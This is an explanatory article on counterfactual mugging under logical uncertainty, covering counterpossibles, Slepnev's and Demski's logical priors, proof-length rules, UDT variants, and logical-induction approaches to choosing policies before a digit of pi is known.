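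In a simpler version of the game, Omega asks what the player would do if someone told it that the digit was even. This question has a definite answer, as the commenter who objected to the edit on 0 acknowledged, because Omega can give the player's program the message "the digit is even" and run it without changing anything. The message is false, but a program can receive a false message in a possible world.

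This version works well enough for a player that cannot calculate the digit before it has to act, because that player has only the message to go on and reacts the same way whether or not the message is true. But a player that can calculate the digit will find out whether the message is true and can use the answer. Suppose that when it hears "even", it pays if it finds that the digit is odd and refuses if it finds that the digit is even. If the digit is odd, Omega's test shows the player paying, and Omega gives it $10,000. If the digit is even, the player keeps its $100. If both cases are equally likely, this player expects to gain $5,000, while a player that always pays expects to gain $4,950.

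Both thought experiments are about what an agent should do after it has established the fact for itself, so the version with a definite answer no longer tests this. Slepnev specified that the player will have enough resources to calculate the digit once it receives the offer, and the paperclip maximizer in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* has already calculated it.

### Taking the shorter proof

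The discussion of Slepnev's post also produced a rule that doesn't require Omega to edit anything. When a premise is false, one can prove both "if the premise holds, the agent pays" and "if the premise holds, the agent refuses". The rule is to accept whichever has the shorter proof. Its proposer noted that people working on these problems already used it for agents that reason about their own possible actions, and suggested that Omega could use it too.

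Consider a player that pays if the millionth digit of pi is even, and suppose the digit is odd. To prove that the player pays if the digit is even, one can assume the digit is even, note that the player's test will find it even, and read off what the program does next. This takes only a few lines for a simple program. To prove that the player refuses if the digit is even, one has to do the very long calculation of the digit, find that it is odd, and derive the refusal from the contradiction with the premise.

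A proof of the second kind is called spurious. It proves the conditional only by refuting the premise, so it would work equally well for any other conclusion. The recommendation of Medium for a program that can only output Low rests on such a proof. The proof-length rule is meant to exclude spurious proofs without defining them. The assumption is that refuting the premise takes a longer proof than following its consequences through the agent's program.

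The rule also works better for programs that are written differently. Suppose the player calculates pi by an unusual formula. Omega doesn't have to find the right expression, because the proof can include a general argument that the unusual formula gives the same digits as the usual one. That argument is about the same length for any digit, whereas the calculation gets longer for later digits, so the honest proof will be the shorter one if the digit is far enough along.

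The rule can fail when the digit is easy to calculate. Another participant observed that it in effect requires the proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" to be much shorter than the proof that the digit is odd. If the parity of any digit had a very short proof, an agent might be unable to arrange a shorter proof about itself, and the participant asked why it should lose $10,000 for that. For example, anyone can prove that the first decimal digit of pi is 1 by showing that pi lies between 3.1 and 3.2. An agent that thinks for a long time before it pays could easily be harder to analyse than that. The shortest proofs that it would pay and that it would refuse would then both be spurious and differ only in their last lines, so Omega's verdict would depend on arbitrary details of notation.

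The reply was that a logical coin may have to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If the coin were a statement such as "1 is not equal to 1", even an agent inclined to commit in advance would have made no commitment, because it would already have known the outcome, so it is unclear whether an updateless agent should pay. This restriction on the bargains is reasonable, but it makes the answer to a question about the agent depend on how hard some unrelated mathematics is.

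Proof length also depends on the axioms. A participant pointed out that anyone who adds a theorem to the axioms can then use it without proving it, so different agents, or one agent in different situations, will disagree about which conditionals have the shorter proofs. In the mugging, Omega has already calculated the digit. If it treats the result as an axiom, the spurious proof takes only a few lines, and the rule is useless to it. Omega therefore has to measure length from a set of axioms that excludes the digit, and the rule does not specify which. A 2013 proposal uses a probability distribution over proofs instead of the single shortest proof.

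The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) describes an approach by Mark Jago on which a rational but limited person may treat subtle impossibilities as open, such as the falsity of Fermat's Last Theorem, but not obvious ones, such as 0 being equal to 1. The approach relies partly on proofs to tell the two apart, and the entry objects that a proof's length may not be a good guide to how obvious its conclusion is.

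### Impossible worlds near and far

Philosophers had discussed conditionals with impossible premises, which they call counterpossibles, well before Nesov and Dai. The standard theory of "if A were true, B would be true" comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this theory, the conditional is true if B is true in all the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds to make the conditional false, so it is trivially true. The theory therefore implies both that every player would have paid if the 10,001st digit had been even and that every player would have refused.

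Timothy Williamson defends this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that treating counterpossibles any other way means giving up several attractive principles of logic. One of them is that if B holds in every possible world where A holds, then B would hold if A did. When A is impossible, there are no possible worlds where A holds, and so none where A holds and B fails. Anyone who keeps the principle without exceptions must therefore accept every counterpossible.

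People often seem to reason about impossibilities without accepting every conclusion. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, an impossible task. Nolan thinks it is true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, but false that every statement would have been true. To explain the difference, he adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. For every proposition that cannot be true, there is at least one impossible world where it is true. He then ranks worlds by their similarity to ours in the relevant respects. A world where every statement is true is about as unlike ours as a world can be. A world much like ours except that Hobbes succeeded is far more similar, so it determines what would have happened if he had.

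Nolan can do this without weakening classical logic, because he changes only the conditional. A contradiction still implies everything, but it no longer follows that everything would be true if the contradiction were. Some logicians prefer a logic in which contradictions do not imply everything. Nolan objects that people can also reason about what would happen if that logic were wrong, and that a logic that allowed for every such case would have hardly any principles left. Blocking the inference from contradictions is also not enough in the mugging. Suppose that Omega adds "the digit is even" to ordinary arithmetic. The usual calculation still shows that the digit is odd. If a player pays only when the digit is even, Omega can derive that the player pays because the digit is even and refuses because it is odd, without inferring anything from the contradiction itself.

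Nolan's account helps make sense of these bargains because it allows "this player would pay if the digit were even" to be true of some players and false of others, even though the digit is odd. It also explains why a spurious proof doesn't settle what a player would do, since a conclusion can follow logically from an impossible premise without being true in the nearest world where the premise holds. Nolan expects most of the nearest impossible worlds to be fairly orderly, with isolated glitches, which fits Nesov's idea of changing one fact while leaving the rest of the agent unchanged.

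He also conjectures that every possible world is nearer to ours than any impossible one, which he calls the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition. This separates the two versions of the mugging. The standard theory can handle what a player would do if told that the digit was even, because the player can receive that message falsely in a possible world. An impossible world is needed only to work out what the player would do if the digit really were even. To work that out, Omega must rank impossible worlds against one another, and the condition does not provide such a ranking.

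At least two worlds could be the nearest one in which the 10,001st digit is even. In the first, calculation is still reliable, so a player who checks the digit finds that it is even. The second has the same physical history as ours, so all calculators and players still get 5 even though the digit is even. A player who always checks, and pays only if the digit is even, would pay in the first world and refuse in the second, so whether it gets the $10,000 depends on which world is nearer.

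Nolan's remarks on similarity don't settle whether the evidence should change to match the supposed fact. He suggests that a world where Hobbes squared the circle might be nearer to ours if later mathematicians also failed to prove that this was impossible, which favours changing the evidence. But he also says that if someone proved pi rational, the disturbance would stay mostly within mathematics and perhaps some mathematical activity. A calculator's display might or might not count as part of that activity. He admits that he would find it hard to prove his judgements of similarity to a sceptic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the ordering of impossible worlds "quite open".

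Omega also can't avoid these judgements by applying general rules of inference. Nolan thinks that almost no rules hold for all counterpossibles, because nearly every rule fails under some sufficiently strange premise. For example, if there were a red rose and a red apple, then ordinarily some flower would be the same colour as some fruit. But suppose only two things were the case: that a red rose existed and that a red apple existed. Nolan holds that it would then not be the case that any flower matched any fruit, since that would be a third thing. He therefore argues that particular inferences are sensible, instead of giving axioms from which someone could calculate the answers.

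A counterpossible is easier to evaluate the more closely it resembles a real mathematical dispute. The philosopher Hartry Field observed that nothing sensible can be said about how things would be if there were no number 17, because it is unclear what mathematics would replace ours. He contrasted this with the axiom of choice, a principle about selecting members from infinitely many sets at once, where mathematicians know a good deal about what would follow if it were false. They can explore that case because the other standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, remain consistent when the denial of choice is added. But any consistent system that can calculate the 10,001st digit of pi proves that it is 5, so Omega has no alternative arithmetic in which to work out what the player would do if the digit were different.

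## Building a prior over inconsistent mathematics

Paying in the mugging is worthwhile only if the player still gives some weight to the digit being odd after calculating that it is even. Slepnev addressed this problem in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, his report on a September 2013 meeting of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wanted an agent to inherit a logical prior from creators who could not calculate the digit. A logical prior is a fixed assignment of weights to mathematical possibilities, including some that are inconsistent. The agent would judge the mugging by these weights, however much it calculated later. But it would still calculate the digit if someone offered it a straight bet, which pays for naming the right parity.

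### Why an ordinary prior excludes the false digit

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that an agent must assign probability zero to the false parity if it is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and its probabilities respect basic logical constraints.

Spreading probability over many theories does not help if all of them are consistent. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski built random theories by drawing one sentence after another and discarding any that contradicted the sentences already accepted. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up in the theory. "The 10,000th digit is odd" has some chance of getting in, but only if the theory leaves out at least one of the axioms needed to calculate the digit. An odd digit therefore has probability zero once the agent takes arithmetic as given.

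Such a prior can still represent uncertainty about statements that the axioms leave open. Yuan gives the example of whether Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. Con(PA) is the statement that no proof from PA's axioms ends in a contradiction, which PA can express as a claim about numbers. Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA). If PA also proves nothing false, it cannot prove the negation of Con(PA) either. Either statement can therefore be added to PA's axioms without creating a contradiction, and an ordinary prior can divide its weight between the two resulting theories. It cannot divide its weight between a digit of pi being even and being odd, because the axioms settle which is true.

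Nobody can run Demski's process exactly, because no general method can confirm that a theory is consistent. His approximation looks for contradictions in each growing theory for a limited time, and raises the limit with every new sample. Early on, it may miss the contradiction between arithmetic and an odd digit, and so give an odd digit some weight, which disappears as the checks get longer. An agent that relied on this approximation would start out willing to pay and later refuse, which is the inconsistency Slepnev wanted to remove.

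Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a sound theory of arithmetic, so any prior that a computer can use will contain some error. But it need not include the particular error that the mugging requires, since a computer can easily get the 10,000th digit right.

### Contradictions too long to find

An obvious way to keep the false digit is to stop checking permanently at some point. Benja Fallenstein proposed a prior of this kind on LessWrong in 2012, and *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* later reused the formalism. A logical world marks each sentence of PA, up to some enormous fixed length, as true or false. The prior discards every world that the first N theorems of PA refute and gives equal weight to the rest. This is like tossing a fair coin for each sentence and starting again whenever the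 results contradict one of those theorems.

Fallenstein's agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff, using the probability of each payoff given that the agent follows that policy. These conditional probabilities would be undefined for a policy with probability zero, so if the agent finds such a policy, it adopts it at once. As in Soares and Fallenstein's procedure, a proof that the agent never follows a policy would make the agent follow it, so PA contains no such proof and every policy keeps some probability.

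Whether any worlds with the false parity remain depends on N. Fallenstein made N so large that the list would settle any digit anyone could hope to calculate, so this agent would refuse to pay. A smaller N would leave distant digits open. A commenter objected that the model left out the hard part, managing the inconsistencies between short proofs that give probabilities and long proofs that give certainties. Fallenstein replied that the aim was only to work out what maximising expected payoff over logical possibilities could mean. To formalise counterfactual mugging, Fallenstein would keep the logical worlds but replace the equal weights with an unspecified prior that made the obvious assumption about distant digits of pi.

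At the MIRI workshop, Slepnev and Paul Christiano first tried to build theories one axiom at a time, adapting an earlier method by Fallenstein and Christiano for building consistent theories. That method starts with an empty theory and goes through all possible axioms. Whenever the theory neither proves nor refutes an axiom, the method adds either the axiom or its negation at random. In the new version, Slepnev and Christiano checked only for local consistency, meaning that the theory has no short proof of a contradiction.

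This version can get stuck. Suppose that "short" means at most 1,000 lines, and that a theory T gives a contradiction in 700 lines if one adds the axiom A, and also in 700 lines if one adds its negation. Then neither can be added. The two proofs together refute T itself, because the first shows that A is false and the second that it is true, but the combined proof has about 1,400 lines, so T passes the check. A check for full consistency would avoid this problem because it would already have rejected T. Fallenstein's logical worlds avoid it too, since they are complete before the checking begins and the true one always survives.

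Slepnev and Christiano considered revising earlier probabilities whenever the process got stuck. They found it hard to ensure that each statement's probability would settle instead of oscillating, and abandoned the idea.

### Scoring theories by their consistency

Their second attempt gave every theory a quality between 0 and 1. Each theory is complete, meaning that for every statement it contains the statement or its negation, but it may be inconsistent. Theories are scored against many local constraints, such as containing B if they contain both A and "A implies B". A theory's quality is the probability that it satisfies a constraint drawn at random from a chosen distribution. A consistent theory satisfies every constraint, so its quality is 1. A statement's quality is that of the highest-quality theory containing it.

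With these scores, a false statement about pi can have a quality only slightly below 1 if some theory accommodates it while violating few constraints. The scoring resembles Nolan's ranking of impossible worlds by their similarity to ours, but uses a number instead of a judgement. Slepnev then defined "A counterfactually implies B" as true when "A and B" has the same quality as A. To find out whether the player would pay if the digit were odd, one would check whether the player pays in the most nearly consistent theory with an odd digit.

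The definition is flawed because it makes PA counterfactually imply both Con(PA) and its negation. Adding either statement to PA gives a consistent theory with quality 1, the same as PA alone. The definition requires only that some best theory with A also contain B, and two equally good theories can differ on B. Requiring all the best theories to contain B would remove the conflict, but PA would then counterfactually imply neither statement. An Omega using this stricter definition could not reach a verdict whenever the best theories differed on what the player does.

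### Drawing proofs at random

The attempt that Slepnev considered successful developed from the rule that accepts the conditional with the shorter proof. The new method gives each proof a probability that falls with its length, rather than choosing one proof, and compares only proofs that answer the same question. Suppose each extra symbol halves the probability, and PA has a 200-symbol proof that a certain act leads to a payoff of 1 and a 210-symbol proof that it leads to a payoff of 2. The first payoff is then 1,024 times as probable as the second. The ratio would be the same if the proofs had 2,000 and 2,010 symbols, so a problem can be complicated without making every answer improbable.

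One way to build the prior is to generate random proofs in PA, favouring shorter ones, and discard the invalid ones. Let A be the agent's program and U the program that calculates the payoff. The probability that U = u if A chooses a certain act is the share of proofs of "if A chooses this act, then U = u" among all proofs that give U a value under that condition. These probabilities add up to 1. For the act the agent actually chooses, the correct payoff has probability 1, because PA cannot prove two different payoffs from a true premise. The method also avoids the trouble with Con(PA), since PA proves neither it nor its negation.

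Nothing in this construction requires the theory to be consistent. Slepnev's example of an inconsistent theory is PA with the added axiom that the billionth digit of pi is even (or odd, whichever is false). One can therefore take several theories T₁, T₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, draw a theory according to the weights, and then draw a valid proof from it. In the final version, the agent chooses a program B to run, for reasons that the straight bet will make clear. Let pᵢ(B, u) be the probability that a random valid proof in Tᵢ shows that if A runs B, then U = u. The conditional probability is then

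P(U = u | A runs B) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(B, u) / Σᵢ Σᵥ wᵢ pᵢ(B, v),

where v runs over all the possible payoffs.

For the mugging, suppose the theories PA + "even" and PA + "odd" each have weight one half, and a program Pay hands over $100 when Omega asks. Suppose also that a random proof in PA + "even" has a one-in-a-million chance of showing that Pay leads to −$100, and a random proof in PA + "odd" has the same chance of showing that it leads to $10,000. Each payoff then has probability one half, so Pay's expected value is $4,950. A program that refuses gets nothing in either theory, so the agent runs Pay.

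If the digit is really even, PA + "odd" also has spurious proofs that Pay leads to other payoffs, but these are long because they must include a calculation of the digit. If a random proof in PA + "odd" had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being one of these, such proofs would shift the probabilities by about one part in two million. Even that shift could be too large if the payoffs had no limit, because "U = 10^100" is only a few symbols longer than "U = 10". The set of possible payoffs therefore has to be limited in advance, as in Fallenstein's model.

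Slepnev noted that an agent can estimate these probabilities as precisely as it likes from a finite sample of proofs. Further sampling improves the estimate but does not change the weights. Even if the agent finds a refutation of PA + "odd", that theory keeps its weight of one half. In Demski's approximation, by contrast, the false digit loses its weight as soon as the checks can refute it.

### Choosing a program to run

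Fixed weights have an unwelcome effect on ordinary bets. Suppose someone pays $100 for correctly saying whether the billionth digit is even or odd, and charges $100 for a wrong answer. If the agent can only answer "even" or "odd", each answer has an expected value of zero. It would accept slightly better odds on either answer without calculating the digit, even if the calculation took no effort.

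Slepnev's solution was to let the agent choose among programs, including one that calculates the digit and then names the parity it finds. With the same two theories, the options compare as follows.

| Game | Program | Payoff if even | Payoff if odd | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight bet | Say "even" | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Straight bet | Say "odd" | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |
| Straight bet | Calculate, then name the parity | +$100 | +$100 | $100 |
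| Mugging | Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Mugging | Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Mugging | Calculate, and refuse if even | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that calculates the digit wins the straight bet in both theories. In the mugging, calculating gains nothing if the agent then refuses to pay on finding an even digit, because Omega withholds the $10,000 from anyone who would refuse. The same weights therefore lead the agent to calculate in the straight bet and to pay in the mugging whatever the calculation shows.

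The third row depends on what the calculation would show in an impossible world. In PA + "odd", a short proof shows that the program wins, because a correct calculation finds the digit's parity and the added axiom states that the digit is odd, so the program outputs "odd". If the digit is really even, there is also a much longer proof that the program loses. It works through the calculation to show that the program outputs "even", which is wrong under the added axiom. The length penalty favours the first proof. In effect, it selects the impossible world where calculation remains reliable over the one where calculators still show the same digit as in ours.

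The idea of choosing a program came from Wei Dai, who described it on a mailing list in January 2011 and later reposted it in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. Dai applied it to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which agent A has 10^100 computing steps and agent B has vastly more. While B works out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate A, learn A's move and then defect. Dai suggested that A should turn itself into a program K, which simulates the original two agents and cooperates only if both turn themselves into K within a time limit. B can prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K in time, so B has a reason to become K, in which case both cooperate.

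Dai's proposal, UDT2, made two changes to updateless decision theory. The agent would choose which program to become, and it would take into account how long it spent deciding. Slepnev adopted only the first change and called the result UDT1.5, in case it turned out to be wrong. His agent accounts for the resources used in calculation only if U does. If U does not, the agent would calculate Savage's remote digit of pi even if the electricity cost more than the prize was worth. When Dai reposted UDT2, he wrote that he was not very happy with it.

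### How much the answer depends on the choice of weights

The weights of one half in the example came from the symmetry between odd and even, and logic does not require them. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* shows that once a model includes impossible worlds, the only constraint on the probability of a statement is that it lies between 0 and 1. The probabilities of a statement and its negation can add up to more than 1 if both are true in some world, or to less than 1 if neither is true in some world.

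Symmetry also gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. Suppose Omega's game depends on whether the billionth digit is 7. Equal weights give a probability of one half if the agent has one theory for "7" and one for "not 7", but one tenth if it has a theory for each of the ten digits. The second answer is more sensible, but it relies on what people know about digits. Slepnev would have the agent inherit that knowledge from its creators. He also writes of theories the agent "cares about", which leaves open whether the weights express belief.

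Agents can disagree considerably about these weights and still make the same bargains. The threshold for paying in the mugging is only 1/101, so paying is worthwhile whether the weight is one half or one tenth. Dai's swap allows a far wider range of weights.

The length penalty can have a larger effect, because it can change the weights themselves. If each extra symbol halves a proof's probability, and the proof that paying leads to $10,000 is seven symbols longer than the proof that it leads to −$100, the odd case counts for 1/128 as much as the even one. Paying then has an expected value of about −$22, and the agent refuses. This could easily happen, since the longer proof has to cover Omega's prediction as well as the digit. In Dai's bargain, a difference of 34 symbols would be enough. One can prevent this by making the probabilities add up to 1 within each theory before combining the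 theories. Proof length then affects only how each theory divides its weight among the possible payoffs.

A gentler penalty on proof length would change the original weights less, but it would give spurious proofs more weight. Suppose that within one theory, the honest proof has 200 symbols and a spurious one with a different conclusion has 300. If each symbol halves the probability, the spurious proof gets almost no weight. If probability is instead inversely proportional to the square of the length, the honest proof gets only 69% of their combined probability. Slepnev did not choose a penalty, and the lengths depend on the proof system. A system that cannot reuse intermediate results may need a far longer proof that a calculation is reliable, and then the honest proofs may lose their advantage in length.

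### Learning from proofs without losing the deal

Demski returned to the problem in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. He was not convinced that the workshop's prior had the properties he wanted, and he thought a useful prior needed more structure than assigning every statement a probability of one half. He wanted an updateless agent to behave like an ordinary learner whenever impossible worlds were irrelevant to its choice. He also wanted the agent to learn the same thing from a proof whether its own theorem-prover or another computer running the same logic produced it. In a system Christiano published the year after the workshop, these two kinds of proof had different effects. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), that system relaxes logical consistency to suit reasoners with limited resources.

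Demski again built theories from random sentences, but rejected a sentence only if it contradicted the earlier ones in a simple logic of "and", "or", "not" and "it is provable that". This logic cannot calculate digits of pi, so it rules out neither the claim that a given digit is even nor the claim that it is odd. A computer can always check whether sentences contradict each other in this logic, which makes the probabilities computable. At first, the probabilities of the ten statements "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" need not add up to 1. When a theorem-prover shows that exactly one of the ten is true, the agent conditions on the fact that this is provable, and the probabilities then add up to 1. The agent chooses a program using the original prior, which also covers cases in which other things are provable, so a deal with an impossible partner can still affect its choice.

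Slepnev replied that he was "not too attached" to his own prior, but found it a little suspicious that Demski's agent conditions on a statement being provable rather than true. Demski answered that an agent choosing by this prior would not fully trust what its later self proved, and would remove any built-in rule that took those proofs as true. Demski had not shown that the probabilities become coherent as proofs accumulate. His agent also learns nothing from a long, unsuccessful search for a proof, which should make the statement less likely.

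Mathematicians change their minds for less formal reasons too. In the discussion of Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield quoted the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces that has since been proved. Experts had no consensus on whether it was true until William Thurston included it in a broader conjecture. They then came to believe both, although Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that updating a prior over mathematics on proven results captures this sort of judgement well, unless someone designs the prior for a restricted subject. Digits of pi are an easy case because nothing is known to favour odd over even. If a bargain depended on an open conjecture, the creators would have to choose the weights using their own sense of what was plausible.

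## Logical induction and choosing a policy before the digit is known

Slepnev's agent gets its weights from creators who think odd and even equally likely. A logical inductor can arrive at such odds by itself, by learning from the mathematics it has already checked. But it keeps learning, so its odds on a particular digit move to certainty once it can calculate that digit. An agent that wants to pay in the mugging therefore needs some way to act on its inductor's earlier odds.

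### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that buys and sells shares in "the 10,000th digit of pi is odd" at 50 cents gives that sentence a probability of one half. The reasoner publishes new prices every day and must trade at them.

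A deductive process proves sentences slowly, adding to a finite list of them each day. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

A trader is a rule that takes the day and the price history and produces an order to buy and sell shares. Only efficiently computable traders matter, meaning those whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, there might be no right price for a sentence that means "my price is below 50 cents". A trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents, when the sentence is true, and sell it at any other price, when it is false. A trader that switches continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price.

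A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. To check this, we value its holdings each day under every assignment of truth values consistent with the sentences proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has never risked more than 50 cents times t, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on, forever.

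Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose that "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, the holdings are worth at least $10 whichever of the two is true.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run such a market. Their algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one firm, giving each a limited budget and admitting more of them every day. It then finds and publishes prices at which the firm can make almost no profit. These prices also stop any single trader from exploiting the market, because if one could, the firm could too.

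### The life of a price

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one and make at least 20 cents on every swing. Similar arguments show that the price of a theorem tends to $1 and that of a refutable sentence to $0. The parity of any digit of pi can be proved, so the price of the sentence "this digit is odd" tends to $1 if the digit is odd and to $0 if it is even.

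Before that, the price can reflect how often similar sentences are true. Suppose a list of sentences describes digits so remote that nobody can compute the nth one by day n. Half of the sentences are true, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite part of the list with a different proportion of true sentences. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches 50 cents as n grows. The digits of pi appear to meet this condition. If they do, the price of "this digit is odd" will stay near 50 cents for a distant digit until the market can calculate it.

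In a logical inductor, the conditional price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. Garrabrant and colleagues show that these conditional prices themselves form a logical inductor for the original theory with B added as an axiom. One might therefore hope to learn what the player does in the world with an odd digit by conditioning on the digit being odd.

This is reasonable only until the deductive process shows that the digit is even. After that, no assignment of truth values fits both the proofs and the extra axiom, so there is no case in which a trader could profit, and the criterion permits any prices. If the price of "the digit is odd" is exactly zero, the paper's definition gives every sentence a conditional price of $1, so "the player pays" and "the player refuses" would both be certain. The paper suggests that this definition can be justified by the rule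 that anything follows from a contradiction. If Omega can use conditional prices to learn what a player would do in the impossible case, it must use prices from before the digit is shown to be even.

Early prices come with few guarantees, however. Most of the theorems about logical inductors describe what happens in the long run, and setting every price on day 23 to zero would not stop a sequence from being a logical inductor. There is also no algorithm that can work out, for every theorem, how long its price will take to come within a given distance of $1. Such an algorithm could be used to determine which sentences are provable, and no algorithm can do that in general. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their own algorithm as impractical, and point out that it gives probabilities but does not choose acts, or even which questions to think about.

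### What the latest prices recommend

The simplest way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to take the act with the highest expected value at current prices. In the mugging, an agent would agree to pay if it had to answer while the price of "the digit is odd" was near 50 cents. But it has time to calculate the digit first, and by the time it answers, the price is close to zero. It therefore refuses, although a little earlier it would have wanted to commit itself to paying.

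Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, gives a version of this failure that avoids most of the usual disputes about impossible worlds. An agent can take 5 or 10. Before choosing, it learns a bit b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A predictor with far more computing power learns b only much later. If b is 1, the agent also receives a bonus of up to 100, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that the agent would have taken the 5 if b had been 0. The agent's utility is

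U = [A + 100 × b × Q(A = 5 | b = 0)] / 1000,

where A is the amount it takes and Q is the predictor's probability. The division by 1000 only keeps the numbers small. Without it, and with a predictor that is always right, the four possible policies have these results.

| If b = 0, take | If b = 1, take | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
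| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

An agent that uses its latest prices gets the first row. When b is 1, its present choice has no effect on what it would have done if b had been 0, so it takes the 10. When b is 0, there is no bonus, so it takes the 10 again. An agent that has not yet seen b can foresee this and will want to commit to taking the 5 when b is 0.

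Garrabrant stipulates that the predictor knows what the agent would do if someone gave it the wrong bit. The bits are independent of arithmetic, so neither value leads to a contradiction. The agent still fails, which suggests that a perfect theory of counterlogicals would not be enough to make it pay in the mugging. He thinks the problem is common in ordinary life. Someone who wants to be able to keep a secret may have to be guarded even when they have nothing to hide, because otherwise people could tell from their silence when they did. Poker players face the same difficulty with their strong and weak hands.

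In ordinary probability theory, the remedy is for the agent to choose a policy using the beliefs it had before it saw b. An ideal Bayesian can always do this, because its current beliefs are a fixed prior conditioned on what it has observed. A logical inductor's prices come instead from a long history of trading, in which some traders have grown rich and others have lost their money. Garrabrant concludes that a logical inductor has no such prior to return to, and calls the resulting obstacle "no updatelessness for computations".

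### A prior that already contains pi

Garrabrant had tried to supply the missing prior with universal inductors. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that is given no theorems, so its prices leave open which axioms hold. Those prices must also form a probability distribution every day. Garrabrant planned to use this distribution to choose a policy specifying what the agent should do for each set of theorems that a separate deductive process might later give it.

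The plan fails because a universal inductor favours patterns with short descriptions. A short program can print the parities of the digits of pi, but a program that prints the same sequence with one wrong entry must be longer because it has to specify the exception. A powerful universal inductor therefore assigns high probability to a sequence that begins like pi continuing like pi, even if it has not been given the axioms of arithmetic as true. Its uncertainty is about which theory it is in, whereas the mugging requires uncertainty about what a particular computation will output.

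Suppose that describing the exception takes 20 extra bits and that each bit halves the weight. The false parity then gets about one millionth of the weight of the true one. That is far below the roughly 1% that the mugging requires, but Dai's bargain would still be worthwhile.

### Averaging over many digits

*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, a post from May 2017, avoids the need for a prior by placing the decision in an endless series, in which Omega plays the mugging with one digit of pi after another. The agent has a finite list of strategies. In each round it calculates the average payoff each strategy would have earned so far, and it switches only if another strategy's average exceeds its current strategy's by more than a fixed margin. The margin prevents it from switching back and forth forever.

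The first ten decimal digits of pi are 1415926535, of which seven are odd and three even. An agent that always paid would have received $10,000 seven times and lost $100 three times, for an average of $6,970 a round, while one that always refused would have received nothing. If half of all digits are odd in the long run, the average for paying approaches $4,950. The agent still pays when it has calculated that the current digit is even, because it doesn't choose its strategy by the payoff from that digit.

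The post proves that if each strategy's average converges, and early mistakes have no permanent effect, the agent's own average ends up within the margin of the best on its list. The proof doesn't determine which series to use. If Omega plays only at the even digits, paying loses $100 every time and the agent learns to refuse. A single meeting with Omega at the 10,000th digit belongs to both the full series and the series of even digits, but the agent learns to pay in the first and refuse in the second. The post compares choosing a series to choosing a prior, and suggests using the broader series when there is no reason to prefer another.

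The agent also relies on being told what each strategy would have earned, and the post assumes a trustworthy system for such counterfactuals without providing one. The agent can also behave badly when a single early decision has permanent consequences, because it ignores those consequences when it chooses.

In the discussion of the post, one participant thought that averaging introduces artificial logical uncertainty. The author saw it more as pretending not to know which problem in the series one is facing. On that reading, the agent goes back to treating Nesov's fixed digit as one whose position Omega picked at random. The odd digits elsewhere in pi are real, so the agent can justify paying without giving any weight to an impossible world. But this justifies paying over a particular digit only if that digit belongs to a suitable series.

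### Choosing early and acting late

Later in 2017, Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* described a simpler way to use a logical inductor. The inductor has no fixed prior, but its early prices can serve as one. An agent facing decision problem n can run its inductor briefly, use the resulting prices to choose a policy, then run the inductor for much longer and let the policy use the later prices.

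Let P_n be the prices at stage n, and let f be a function that grows much more slowly than n, such as a logarithm. The early stage is m = f(n). Let Π_n be the set of available policies, each of which is a program that takes the prices P_n and returns an act. The agent then follows three rules:

best(n) = the π in Π_n that maximises E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = π]

policy(n) = a random member of Π_n if exploration(n) is true, and best(n) otherwise

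A(n) = the act that policy(n) returns when given P_n

E_m is the expected value at the early prices, and U(x) is the payoff in problem x. The first rule uses x instead of n because n can be too large for the early market to have sensible beliefs about it. The agent therefore estimates how well a policy would do in some problem x whose early stage is m. If f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2, rounded down, then every problem from 8,192 to 16,383 has early stage 13, including problem 10,000. The agent picks a policy that looks good for that whole block, and the policy can use the later prices to respond to the details of the agent's own problem.

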